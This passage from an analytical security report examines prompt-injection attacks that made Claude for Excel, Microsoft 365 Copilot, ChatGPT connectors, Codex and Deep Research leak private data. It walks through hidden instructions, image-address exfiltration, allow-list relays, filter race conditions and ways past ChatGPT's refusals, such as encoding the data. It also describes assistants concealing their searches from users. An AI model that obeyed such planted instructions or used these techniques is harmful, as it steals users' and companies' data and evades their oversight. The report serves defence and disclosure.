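Both attacks took data only from the workbook the user had open, whereas the script in ChatGPT for Google Sheets followed links to eleven more workbooks. The assistant could read every tab of the open workbook, so keeping the imported statistics on a separate sheet did not protect the financial model. The formula in CellShock sent only a summary of the workbook, but a summary of revenue projections and margins could still harm a company that hasn't published its results.

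By June 2026, the Excel add-on had also gained support for the connectors in a user's Claude account. Pluto Security, a firm that helps companies adopt AI products safely, examined the add-on's traffic that month. It found that Anthropic's standing instructions stated that the model could not send messages or contact outside services, but the request containing those instructions also included tools for Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar. A single follow-up question from the user got Claude to use them. Anthropic answered that the add-on was working as designed and that the instructions were product guidance, not a security control.

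In Pluto Security's test the user asked for the connector, so the test does not show that hidden text in a sheet could have the same effect. But an attacker might now hope to steal more than one workbook. Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, also titled *Use Claude for Excel*, says that one conversation can span the user's open workbook, presentation, document and inbox.

### What an approval prompt must show

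Anthropic promises on its product page, *Claude for Microsoft 365*, that "Nothing goes out or gets saved until you say so." This protects users only if they can tell what they are approving. Before approving a formula like the one in CellShock, a user needs to know that it will send data out of the workbook, which data it will send and to whom. The approval prompt should take this information from the formula itself, because the assistant's description may repeat the attacker's false explanation.

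Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, software should show users a tool's inputs before each call, partly to prevent exfiltration. The equivalent for a formula is to show the whole web address, because the site name identifies only the recipient and the data is in the rest of the address.

A user who is shown every change may still not notice which ones are dangerous. ShortcutXL, another AI tool for spreadsheets, by default displays each cell's value before and after an edit, which makes a corrected number easy to check. But someone reviewing two hundred changed cells could easily miss one whose formula contacts a server. The tool also lets users switch to approving all edits.

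Google Sheets warns that formulas may exchange data with outside parties but does not identify the formulas. In the forum post *Some formulas are trying to send and receive data from external parties*, a user of a budgeting spreadsheet asked how to find them before clicking "allow". They turned out to be IMAGE formulas, and the user suggested that Google list the cells. The warning appears only once per sheet, according to Google, and one editor's answer applies to all collaborators. An editor who allows access so that a company logo can load may therefore also allow a formula that an assistant inserts months later.

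Tools that ask for approval only once per session have the same problem over a shorter period. Consent to send data should cover only the formula and destination shown on the screen. The tool also has to ask for approval before data leaves by any other route, including scripts, which bypassed the approval setting in ChatGPT for Google Sheets.

People may stop reading confirmation prompts if they often have to approve harmless formulas. Anthropic's list of functions that require confirmation includes WEBSERVICE and IMAGE, which let whoever writes the formula choose the server. It also includes STOCKHISTORY, which retrieves share prices, and INDIRECT, which turns text into a cell reference. A better rule would be to refuse any formula that contacts a server unless the user has supplied the address. Under that rule, the user in CellShock could still have had a chart, because Excel can draw one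 from the workbook's own data.

### What carries over from macro viruses

Microsoft has already had to rely less on user approval for macros. Excel used to open a downloaded file with its macros switched off and offer an "Enable content" button. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet by default (Microsoft, *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*). The new banner has no such button, so a user who wants to run the macros has to unblock the file in its properties.

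The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency, also considers it unrealistic to expect users to decide correctly every time whether to run a macro. *Restricting Microsoft Office macros* (2012, last updated in 2023) rates the security benefit of disabling all macros as very high, and the benefit of letting users decide without further safeguards as low. Someone approving an assistant's formula faces a similar decision, often in the middle of other work.

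The block on internet macros relies on the Mark of the Web, a tag that Windows attaches to downloaded files and email attachments. The tag applies to the whole file, so a table that someone copies from a web page into their own workbook has no tag. A similar tag could help against prompt injection only if it stayed with the imported cells and the assistant's software restricted what the assistant could do after reading them. Blocking macros would not have stopped CellShock, because Claude for Excel cannot write macros and the attack needed only a formula.

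Code signing helps even less. A company can allow only macros signed by publishers it trusts, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants independent assessors to check each macro before anyone signs it. They can do this because a macro is a program they can inspect. A supplier could also sign a table of growth statistics, but the signature would only confirm who sent it. Whether a sentence in the table acts as a command depends on the model that reads it and on what the user has asked for.

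PromptArmor's point that macro controls miss plain text is true of controls that inspect incoming files. But the text cannot send anything until the assistant turns it into a formula, and Excel can block that formula regardless of who wrote it. PromptArmor advises administrators to restrict formulas and other content that can make network requests. The Australian Signals Directorate prefers a similar approach to macros, disabling them for everyone without a business need. A finance team whose spreadsheets never fetch anything from the web could block these formulas and lose very little.

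## Two leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot through automatically loaded images

To attack the spreadsheet assistants, an attacker had to get text into a workbook that the victim would use. Microsoft 365 Copilot reads its users' email as well as their files, so an attacker could reach it by sending an email. In 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, showed that one such email could make Copilot leak company data through an image in its answer, an attack the team named EchoLeak. A year later the data security company Varonis published SearchLeak, which also sent data out of Copilot through an image.

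Microsoft had several defences against such leaks, but most failed because of gaps in ordinary web engineering that a better language model would not have closed.

### How EchoLeak worked

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone can email those employees. The attacker's email needs only text, with no attachment or malicious program, and it can sit in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it.

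Later the employee asks Copilot a question, perhaps about parental leave rules. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files and adds relevant passages to its context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the attacker's email appears to cover the subject, the search returns it alongside the company's documents. Aim Labs did not know how Microsoft's search ranked results, but it wrote the email so that questions on various subjects would retrieve it.

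The outsider's text and the company's data are now in the same context. Copilot follows the email's instructions to find something sensitive and write it into the address of an image, so the attacker doesn't need to know what data the company has. When the browser displays the answer, it tries to load the image, and the request carries the data to the attacker's server.

Anything in the context could leak this way, including the earlier conversation, whatever Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the company. That is much less than the whole mailbox, but an employee's later questions could trigger the attack again. The victim was unlikely to notice, because Aim Labs got Copilot to leave the malicious email out of the sources it normally names. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, that the image would have looked broken.

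Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares the email to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged program to reach protected files. This is the confused deputy problem Hardy described, with Copilot in place of the compiler.

### Four defences and what each took for granted

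Microsoft used a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, to detect prompt injections before they reached Copilot's main model. The EchoLeak email got through because it read like instructions to the employee who received it.

The classifier depended on attacks looking different from normal mail, but office mail is full of instructions. "Collect the March figures and send them to the auditor" could be a manager's request or an attack, depending on who wrote it and who the auditor is. Ravia blames a shortage of good training data, since real injections vary so much in subject, tone and language. More data would probably help with familiar kinds of attack, but it would not remove the overlap with legitimate requests. A classifier strict enough to block every email containing an instruction would also block most legitimate mail.

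**Link removal.** Copilot filtered links to outside sites out of its answers. But Markdown has more than one way to write a link. The filter missed some of these forms, and the application still turned them into links the user could click.

The filter missed some links that the rendering software recognised, although Microsoft had assumed that both would recognise the same ones. This gap alone gave Aim Labs a one-click attack. The filter had the same gap for images, which browsers load without a click. Unlike the classifier's mistake, this was an ordinary bug that a programmer could fix permanently, for example by checking links after the application has converted the answer into a web page, when a link has the same form however the model wrote it.

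The image still would not load at first, because Copilot's content security policy did not permit the attacker's server. The policy was in one respect the strongest defence, since it did not depend on recognising an attack or a piece of notation. The browser would have refused the request however the attacker had worded the email.

But a content security policy controls only which servers the browser contacts. It can't stop a permitted server from forwarding the request to another server, so it protects data only if no permitted server will do this.

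The policy's protection depended on which sites Microsoft had put on its allow list. The list Ravia published has 29 different entries, most of them for Microsoft services, and 11 permit every subdomain of a site. One of those 11 covers SharePoint, where each customer has a subdomain, so an attacker can get a permitted subdomain by becoming a customer.

Aim Labs first found a SharePoint function that would fetch an outside address on request, but to use it, the attacker would have had to persuade the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. The researchers then found a service in Microsoft Teams that did the same without an invitation. They had Copilot write an image address that pointed to Teams and contained the attacker's address, which in turn contained the stolen data. The browser allowed the request because Teams was on the list of allowed sites, and Teams then contacted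 the attacker's server.

The allow list included every address run by Microsoft as a safe place to send data. Microsoft ran the Teams service, but whoever wrote the request chose which address the service would contact next. Teams became a second confused deputy because an attacker could use its place on the allow list to reach an address that was not on the list.

### Why four layers did not multiply

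Security engineers like to stack defences so that one catches what another misses. If each of four layers stopped 90% of attacks, and their failures were independent, only one attack in 10,000 would succeed:

$$(1 - 0.9)^4 = 0.0001$$

This calculation does not apply to an attacker who can study the layers one at a time. Aim Labs got the email past the classifier, then a link past the filter, then an image, and then looked for a permitted site that would forward the request. The gaps in the link filter and the allow list were also predictable. Chance affected whether Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions, but it had very little effect on the steps that were supposed to stop the data from leaving.

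### From the report in January to publication in June

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, the first repairs followed in April and Microsoft deployed a full fix on its servers in May. Aim Labs and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack before the fix.

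According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft responded in part by having Copilot strip embedded images and the kind of link used in the attack from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain situations.

No one is known to have used EchoLeak to steal data. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak had affected no customers, and the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes a 14 June assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft was in a good position to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. But outsiders can't repeat that check, and it could only have covered the period for which Microsoft still had logs.

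### Was it zero-click, and was it the first?

EchoLeak required the user to ask Copilot a question. It was zero-click only in the sense that this counts as normal use. Reddy and Gujral assume that the victim "will at least occasionally invoke Copilot". In *EchoLeak*, by the research team at another security firm, Zenity Labs, the user asks about earnings reports before anything leaks.

"Zero-click" has a stricter meaning for phone spyware, where receiving a message can be enough for the attack to work. The EchoLeak email would have worked only if the employee used Copilot and asked a question that retrieved the email. Ravia gives no figure for how often that happened, and an attacker could not have known whether or when it would. The attack is therefore less alarming than "zero-click" might suggest, though sending the same email to a thousand employees would cost almost nothing.

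The claim to be first is weaker. Rehberger had shown in 2023 that Bing Chat could leak a conversation through an image without a click, and a shared document had caused the same kind of leak from Google's Bard. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, called the attack an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Zenity Labs said the attack path against Copilot had been public for almost a year.

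Ravia's claim is narrower than his title. He writes that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to malicious content or severely limited what the attacker could take. The Bing Chat victim did have the attacker's page open, and the Bard demonstration took only chat history. EchoLeak may well have been the first attack on a widely used product to avoid both limitations. Reddy and Gujral go further, calling it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in real use. Their claim is hard to accept, because the earlier demonstrations also took data from live products and nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim.

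Aim Labs added delivery by email. The attacker no longer had to get the victim to open a page or a document, because Copilot found the message when it searched the mailbox for other reasons.

### How SearchLeak worked

Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which employees use to find emails, meetings and files. A link to the search page could contain a query. An attacker could replace the query with instructions, which Copilot carried out in the victim's account as soon as the victim clicked the link.

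The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so the usual advice to check the address would not have helped, as with the fake login windows in Google Sheets. Filters that look for suspicious sites would not have helped either. The attacker could send the link by email, chat or any other means.

SearchLeak put the attacker's instructions in a link, and the search page passed them to the assistant as the user's request. In the attacks described so far, the instructions were in a document or message that the assistant was reading. Even a model that always ignored instructions in emails would have followed SearchLeak's, because it is supposed to do what the user asks. The simplest protection would be to display the text from the link and wait for the user to submit it.

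The instructions made Copilot find an email and put its subject line into an image address. Subject lines can be sensitive because some services put one-time login codes in them. Varonis says the attack could also have taken message contents, calendar details and private files from SharePoint and OneDrive. That is plausible because Copilot could search all of these with the victim's permissions, but the worked example in Varonis's report takes only a subject line.

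Microsoft had a filter for dangerous output here too. Once Copilot had finished an answer, the filter converted any web-page code in it into plain text, so the browser would display the code for an image instead of loading the image. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it. As soon as the code for the image arrived, the browser tried to load it, and so sent the request before the filter ran.

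Programmers call this a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. The filter could recognise the image, but it acted too late. Varonis recommends cleaning the text as the browser displays it. An application could also hold back the whole answer until the filter has checked it, though users would have to wait longer.

The content security policy still prevented the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, but it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a web address the user supplies. The image address in Copilot's answer pointed to this Bing function and included the address of a picture on the attacker's server. Bing's servers, which the browser's policy does not cover, requested that second address, and the attacker read the email's title in the log of the receiving server.

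This last step is a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to make a request. Varonis notes that such flaws have been around for more than a decade. An attacker normally gains little by making Bing fetch an image from the attacker's own server, but here the request carried private data that Copilot had written into the image's address.

### Why SearchLeak has three ratings

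News reports gave SearchLeak three different ratings. Two come from Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June under the identifier CVE-2026-42824, which lists the severity as "Critical" and the score as 6.5 out of 10. The third, a score of 7.5, comes from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue.

"Critical" is a label from Microsoft's severity scale. The numbers come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which 6.5 counts as medium and critical starts at 9.0. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explains that the two scores differ because Microsoft accounted for the victim's click, while the National Vulnerability Database assumed the attack needed no action from the user.

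The CVSS formula shows that this accounts for the entire gap. If a flaw's effects stay within one component, the score is the sum of a value for impact and a value for ease of attack, rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw like SearchLeak, which can expose all of a system's data but can't alter or disable anything, has an impact of 3.595. An attack over the internet that needs no account and no special conditions scores 3.887 for ease if the victim does nothing, and 2.835 if the victim has to take part:

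$$3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430 \rightarrow 6.5$$

$$3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482 \rightarrow 7.5$$

Microsoft's number fits the attack better, because SearchLeak did nothing until someone clicked the link.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and SearchLeak 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database scored both 7.5. For EchoLeak, but not for SearchLeak, Microsoft assumed that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data. With those assumptions, SearchLeak would have scored 8.2, so the click it required explains 1.1 points of the difference and the assumptions explain the other 1.7. It is unclear why Microsoft treated only EchoLeak as extending beyond one component, since in both attacks Copilot read the victim's data and a second Microsoft service sent the data out. The scores are also a poor guide to which attack was worse for a company. SearchLeak needed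 a click but let the attacker choose what to search for, whereas the EchoLeak attacker depended on what the employee's question had brought up.

Microsoft's record says that nobody had exploited SearchLeak and that the company had already fixed the problem.

### What the second leak says about the first repair

EchoLeak and SearchLeak entered Copilot in different ways and got past different output filters, but their last steps were almost the same. The browser sent a request to a Microsoft service on the allow list, and that service fetched an address the attacker had chosen.

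The published details of the EchoLeak repair suggest why it did not prevent the second leak. Removing certain links and images from incoming email and keeping outside messages away from Copilot do not help when the instructions arrive in a link to the search page. The repair may have stopped EchoLeak completely and still left the design error of permitting sites based on who owned them, without considering what they would do with a request.

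Bing was already on the allow list that Ravia published in 2025. After EchoLeak, an obvious next step was to check the other entries for services that would fetch any address they received. Varonis now recommends this kind of review. If Microsoft carried one out in 2025, it missed Bing's image search or judged it harmless.

Varonis says that SearchLeak needed all three of its flaws, so quickly fixing any one of them protects customers from that attack. But the flaws left unfixed can be used in another attack. An attacker who already has a relay on the allow list needs only a new way in and a new way past the filter.

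A stricter list could remove the relays by letting Copilot's pages load images only from servers that do nothing but store pictures. Microsoft would leave search engines, preview services and customers' own sites off the list. Someone would have to maintain it, because a service that is harmless today may later gain a function for fetching addresses. This is a lot of work for a company with as many products as Microsoft, and some pictures would stop appearing in the meantime.

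### A policy that changed from one program to the next

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* shows in more detail how Microsoft managed these lists. Rehberger reported the main flaw in October 2025, after the EchoLeak repair and before SearchLeak became public. Copilot had gained a preview that displayed web pages inside the chat. The preview removed ordinary images, but a page could still make the browser load other things, including fonts. The policy for fonts was looser than the one for images, and a font request can carry data in its address just as an image request can.

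In one demonstration, the victim opened a shared Word document containing hidden instructions and typed only a greeting to Copilot. Copilot looked up an email in the victim's mailbox and opened a preview that sent the email's contents to Rehberger's server. He also ran the attack in Excel. In November, Microsoft confirmed it could reproduce the problem, and it finished the fix on 5 March 2026.

Rehberger found that Copilot's content security policy depended on the application it ran in, so Copilot in Word could have different limits from Copilot on a SharePoint page. Some of the policy's lists of allowed sources included Microsoft's test systems, and some entries contained what looked like the account names of individual employees. He concluded that the policy was "not a reliable security boundary in Copilot". His evidence supports that conclusion for the lists he saw, but not for content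 security policies in general, since a short, centrally controlled list would not have had these problems.

### Reprompt, CoSnitch and ReLeak

Varonis also found two one-click attacks on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, called Reprompt and CoSnitch. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. In CoSnitch, a link made Copilot search the victim's connected accounts, such as Gmail, and send out the results by opening a web address, so the attack didn't need an image.

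The latest disclosure, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, reports three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It comes from the team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs and part of the security company Cato Networks. Each attack begins with an email that the victim doesn't have to open. As with EchoLeak, the attack takes effect only when the victim asks Copilot for something and Copilot retrieves the email. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

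Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image route went through Bing. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by early June, so some way of using Bing as a relay apparently stayed open for at least three more months. The SearchLeak fix may have addressed only the link and the timing of the filter, or only one of several Bing functions. Either way, an attacker could still use the same trusted site to get data past the browser's policy.

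The code route had a similar problem. According to its documentation, the sandbox where Copilot ran the code should have had no outside connections, but AIAIAI.FYI notes that the block failed. A customer who had read the documentation would have had good reason to think data could not leave this way.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems and has an interest in saying so, but the same combination of an unread email, an image and a relay on Microsoft's own allow list worked in early 2025 and again in 2026. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the basic flaw was the use of trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that fixing it would take either ad hoc controls or a new design. Microsoft's known repairs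 are mostly ad hoc controls.

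## How one shared document reached the rest of a Google Drive through ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can give it access to their files by adding connectors to accounts such as Google Drive, SharePoint or GitHub, whereas Microsoft 365 Copilot comes with access to its user's mail and files. In August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security firm Zenity showed at the Black Hat conference that hidden text in one document could make ChatGPT search a victim's Google Drive and send out what it found.

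Zenity's researchers presented the attack under the name AgentFlayer, which also covers their attacks on Salesforce, Microsoft and other products. Zenity had a commercial interest in the finding, since it advertised its own protection for AI agents in the same announcement, but OpenAI took the flaw seriously enough to patch it.

### From a summary to a search

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a version of the attack that starts with an uploaded file. The victim has connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, where one of the files contains API keys. The attacker prepares an ordinary-looking document with instructions in tiny white text. The victim uploads it to ChatGPT and asks for a summary.

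According to the hidden text, the user no longer wants a summary but urgently needs the keys from their Drive. ChatGPT searches the Drive, copies the keys into the address of an image and includes the image in its answer. The user's browser requests the image, and the attacker reads the keys in a log. The hidden text also instructs ChatGPT not to mention the search, so the user sees a picture and a friendly closing line.

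The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports a version of the attack in which the attacker shares a Google document with the victim. The document appears in the victim's Drive without the victim uploading anything. When the victim later asks ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting, ChatGPT finds the document while looking for notes and follows the instructions hidden in it instead.

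Zenity calls its attack zero-click, which is accurate if uploading a file counts as normal use. Radware, another security firm, classed a similar attack through an uploaded file as one-click. In the first version of Zenity's attack, the victim has to upload the document, but ChatGPT is then certain to read it. The second version needs no cooperation from the victim, but it does nothing until a search retrieves the document. Zenity Labs adds that a malicious employee could make this more likely by planting instructions in every document they can edit.

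The Decoder notes that the attack could take only small amounts of data, not whole documents. But it could still take an API key, which is short enough to fit in an image address and may give access to a company's database.

### Why one document was enough

The attacker's document contained no secrets, but through the search tool it gave access to the user's account, which held all the valuable data.

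The connector uses the user's permissions no matter which file prompted the search, so ChatGPT is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. According to OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*, the connector covers files and folders that the Google account "can already access". This includes files that colleagues have shared with the user, so one employee's mistake can expose other people's work.

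The script in the Google Sheets attack had to follow links from one workbook to the next, so it could not have reached a file that nothing linked to. A search can find files without following links. Someone who steals a password may also have to look through ten years of files, whereas here the attacker names a kind of secret and ChatGPT finds it. In the shared-document version, the search tool brings the attacker's instructions into the context and then finds the keys.

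An approval prompt before each search might help. OpenAI now offers several permission settings for apps, its current name for connectors. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT requests approval before it reads an app's information. Under "Allow read actions", it requests approval only for changes, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. A Drive search is a read, so the attacker's search would run without approval under the second setting.

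The stricter setting gives the victim a chance to notice the attack. Someone who has uploaded a file for a summary might wonder why ChatGPT wants to search their Drive. But someone who has asked about a meeting expects a search, and could spot the attack only if the prompt showed what ChatGPT was searching for. Neither setting changes what the connector can reach. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that to reduce this access, the user has to disconnect the app or ask an administrator to disable it.

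### Why the link check let the keys out

Zenity's first attempt failed because ChatGPT didn't display the image, which the researchers had pointed to a little-known test server. In December 2023, OpenAI had added a check on whether a web address was safe before ChatGPT loaded an image from it.

The researchers then put a picture on a large, reputable cloud storage service and used the picture's address instead, which the check accepted. But anyone can open an account on that service, and customers can see the requests for their own files, including text added to the address. The check was inadequate because it was based on the host's reputation rather than on who controlled the file and could read its log.

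Microsoft's allow list had a similar flaw, but the attackers in EchoLeak and SearchLeak still needed a trusted service to forward the request to their own server. Zenity's attack needed no forwarding, because an attacker could become a customer of the trusted host.

Rehberger had reported this host to OpenAI ten months earlier, in October 2024, along with other ways around the check. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he used the same storage service to take a user's recent conversations. That December, the security firm Tenable reported a related problem. The check always accepted Bing links, some of which redirect to other sites. OpenAI acknowledged the report the same day, but Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) lists six later requests for an update and describes the flaw as unresolved.

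Rehberger recommended that OpenAI publish its list of trusted sites and let business customers change it. Customers had no way to find out which sites ChatGPT would send data to. A public list would also have helped attackers, but they could already find weak entries by trial and error.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI quickly patched the flaw Zenity had shown. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a stricter link check introduced around August 2025 stopped the attacks from Black Hat. The current version tests whether the exact address was already public, as OpenAI explained in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026).

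Rehberger considers this a significant improvement but points out that it addresses only how data leaves. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* also warns that some network features carry risks, especially prompt injection, that the industry's defences can't yet fully address.

### What a second connector adds

Most other connectors, like a mailbox connector, bring in both private data and text from strangers. The examples below are from PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, which lists what common services bring in.

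| Connected service | Private data it adds | Text that outsiders can put there |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Contracts, passwords, legal correspondence | Messages and attachments from any sender |
| Calendar | Agendas, attendees, attached documents | Titles and descriptions of invitations |
| Shared documents | Financial models, board papers | Files and comments from outside collaborators |
| Code hosting | Source code, stored secrets | Bug reports and proposed changes |
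| Customer records | Contact details, contract terms | Web forms and survey answers |

An attacker can plant instructions in one service and steal data from another. If a user connects $n$ services, and each can both carry instructions and hold something worth stealing, the attacker has $n^2$ combinations of entry point and target, so five services give 25. The real number is lower when outsiders can't write to some of the services, but it still grows faster than the number of services.

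Blocking outsiders from sharing documents into a company's Google Drive stops the shared-document version of Zenity's attack, but an attacker could still use email if an employee has connected both Gmail and Drive to ChatGPT. For example, the attacker might send the employee an email about a late delivery, with hidden instructions below the signature to search Drive for salary data. When the employee asks ChatGPT to summarize the morning's mail, the Gmail connector brings the email into the context, and ChatGPT follows the instructions. The Drive connector returns the files because the employee has permission to open them, and the data leaves through whatever outbound channel is available.

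The company's sharing settings don't stop the attack, because the attacker never accesses Drive directly. Both connectors work as designed. A security team that reviewed each one separately could reasonably conclude that Drive contained no text from strangers, and would miss that such text comes in through the mailbox.

Zenity Labs (2025) has shown this combination in practice, announcing that an injection triggered by email gave access to connected Google Drive accounts. In *ZombieAgent*, Radware argues more generally that any service ChatGPT can read through a connector may supply the stolen data or carry the attacker's instructions. Radware demonstrated its attacks mainly on Gmail, and OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025.

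OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory, the store of facts it keeps between conversations, once it had used a connector in a chat. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and a connector afterward. A file could plant instructions in the memory, and ChatGPT would then use connectors to follow them in later chats, so the victim had to share the file only once. Rules that separate features have to cover every order in which an assistant might use them, and each new feature adds more orders to check.

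Some connectors also give an attacker a way to get data out. In PromptArmor's example, a company connects an assistant to Confluence, where it keeps internal articles, and to Zendesk, where it answers customers. A customer files a support ticket containing hidden instructions, and the assistant posts a confidential article as its reply. Blocking images would not prevent this, because the company connected Zendesk in order to write to customers.

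The number of possible app combinations is rising quickly. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, counted 122 apps in ChatGPT's catalogue in December 2025 and 888 by early May 2026. These apps share one conversation, and the model has no reliable record of which app contributed which text. In tests on six ChatGPT models, text from a malicious app could change how ChatGPT used a harmless one, for example by altering the city in a hotel search. They did not test data theft, leaving it to future work. They contrast the design with phones, whose operating systems keep apps apart. Separating ChatGPT's apps as strictly would prevent it from combining a flight search with a calendar, and people connect both so that it can do this.

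### The Codex connector leak

In 2026 OpenAI released Codex for Everything, an update that extended its coding agent, Codex, to everyday office work. It added more than 90 plugins and features, including one for sorting email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* shows how a single email could make Codex leak other emails from the same inbox.

The user asks Codex to go through their emails, one of which is from an outsider and contains hidden instructions. Codex doesn't display the emails as it reviews them, so the user can't notice the instructions. Codex then writes an image whose address leads to a Google Form with the contents of other emails already filled in. Loading the image submits the form, and the attacker reads the emails in the form's responses. PromptArmor's demonstration took complete messages, including legal correspondence and financial plans, whereas Zenity's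 had taken only short keys.

Trusting the form because Google hosts it is a mistake, since the attacker owns it. The email program Superhuman had already made this mistake, and Willison (2026) traced a leak there in January to a content security policy that allowed images from the Google site that hosts these forms. PromptArmor doesn't explain whether Codex checked the address against a list or loaded every image.

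OpenAI had published its stricter rule for web addresses in January, but the Codex attack still worked in April. When Rehberger reviewed the rule, he had warned that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the protection or use it, and recalled that the company had earlier left it out of its Mac and iPhone apps. A company with many products has to add the same defence to each of them, because an attacker can use any product that lacks it.

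PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for OpenAI. HackerOne asked for more details on 6 May and confirmed the problem on 14 May. PromptArmor published its findings on 21 May. It says OpenAI has fixed the flaw but quotes no explanation from the company.

OpenAI did explain a very similar flaw that July, in the Codex app for Mac. It submitted an entry to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026). The app loaded images from any outside address in the model's answers, so an injected instruction could send out API keys, source code or data from connected tools. OpenAI knew of no real attacks that used the flaw. The entry credits a researcher called wuzzi23 and, for an independent report, Itay Ravia, who had described EchoLeak. It does not mention PromptArmor, so OpenAI may have been describing a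 separate discovery of the same weakness.

The fix for the Mac app was simpler than the link check in ChatGPT. The app no longer loads any outside images from the model's answers, so it needs no check for which hosts are trustworthy. Users lose some pictures, which matters little in a tool for writing code and sorting mail. OpenAI advised anyone who couldn't upgrade to keep untrusted content and data from connected tools out of the app, which would mean giving up the email sorting that PromptArmor had tested.

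## How Atlassian Rovo and ChatGPT Deep Research leaked data by opening web pages

Removing outside images from an assistant's answers, as OpenAI did in the Codex app for Mac, stops the user's browser from sending data to an attacker. But many assistants can also open web pages themselves. An injected instruction can make the assistant open a page on the attacker's server, and the page's address can carry stolen text just as an image address can.

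Radware demonstrated this in September 2025 with Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that browses the web on its own. In August 2026 PromptArmor reported a similar leak from Rovo, the AI assistant of the software company Atlassian. The Rovo attack worked even when the organisation had switched off web search.

### Whose computer sends the request

If Alice's assistant puts an image in its answer, her browser fetches it. The request starts on her laptop and crosses her company's network, so several controls could block or record it, including the browser's content security policy, security software on the laptop, and the web gateway through which many companies route employees' traffic.

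If the assistant opens a page instead, the model makes a tool call and the provider's servers send the request. Alice's laptop communicates only with the provider, as usual, and her screen may show nothing unusual. Neither her browser nor her company's gateway handles the attacker's address, so the company could search its own network logs without finding the leak.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* calls these client-side and service-side leaks, and argues that service-side leaks are harder to mitigate. That is true for the customer, but the provider is better placed to mitigate them than client-side leaks, because all requests leave from its own servers, where it can log them and apply one rule for every user. With images, OpenAI had to add its protection to each app separately.

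Opening a web page changes nothing in the user's account, so an assistant that asks for approval only before making changes will open one without asking.

### ShadowLeak

OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025. The user gives it a topic, and it spends five to 30 minutes reading websites and documents before it delivers a report. It can also read connected accounts such as Gmail, so it may read private mail and browse the web freely in the same run.

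In Radware's demonstration, the attacker sends an email that appears to be about a company restructuring. Hidden text in the email instructs the agent to find an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the mailbox and look that person up in an online staff directory, which is really the attacker's server. Later the user asks Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a new employee. The agent reads the attacker's email along with a genuine one from the personnel department. It then opens a URL on the attacker's server that contains the employee's details, without asking the user first.

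Radware's report also describes the attempts that failed, which most reports of this kind omit. ChatGPT refused plain requests to send personal data to an outside address, and several disguised ones. When it did accept the task, it treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Radware made progress by studying the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed and finding out which tool opened pages. Even then, some requests failed and others arrived without the data. Finally, the agent would not put readable personal details into an address, and Radware got around this by having the model encode them first.

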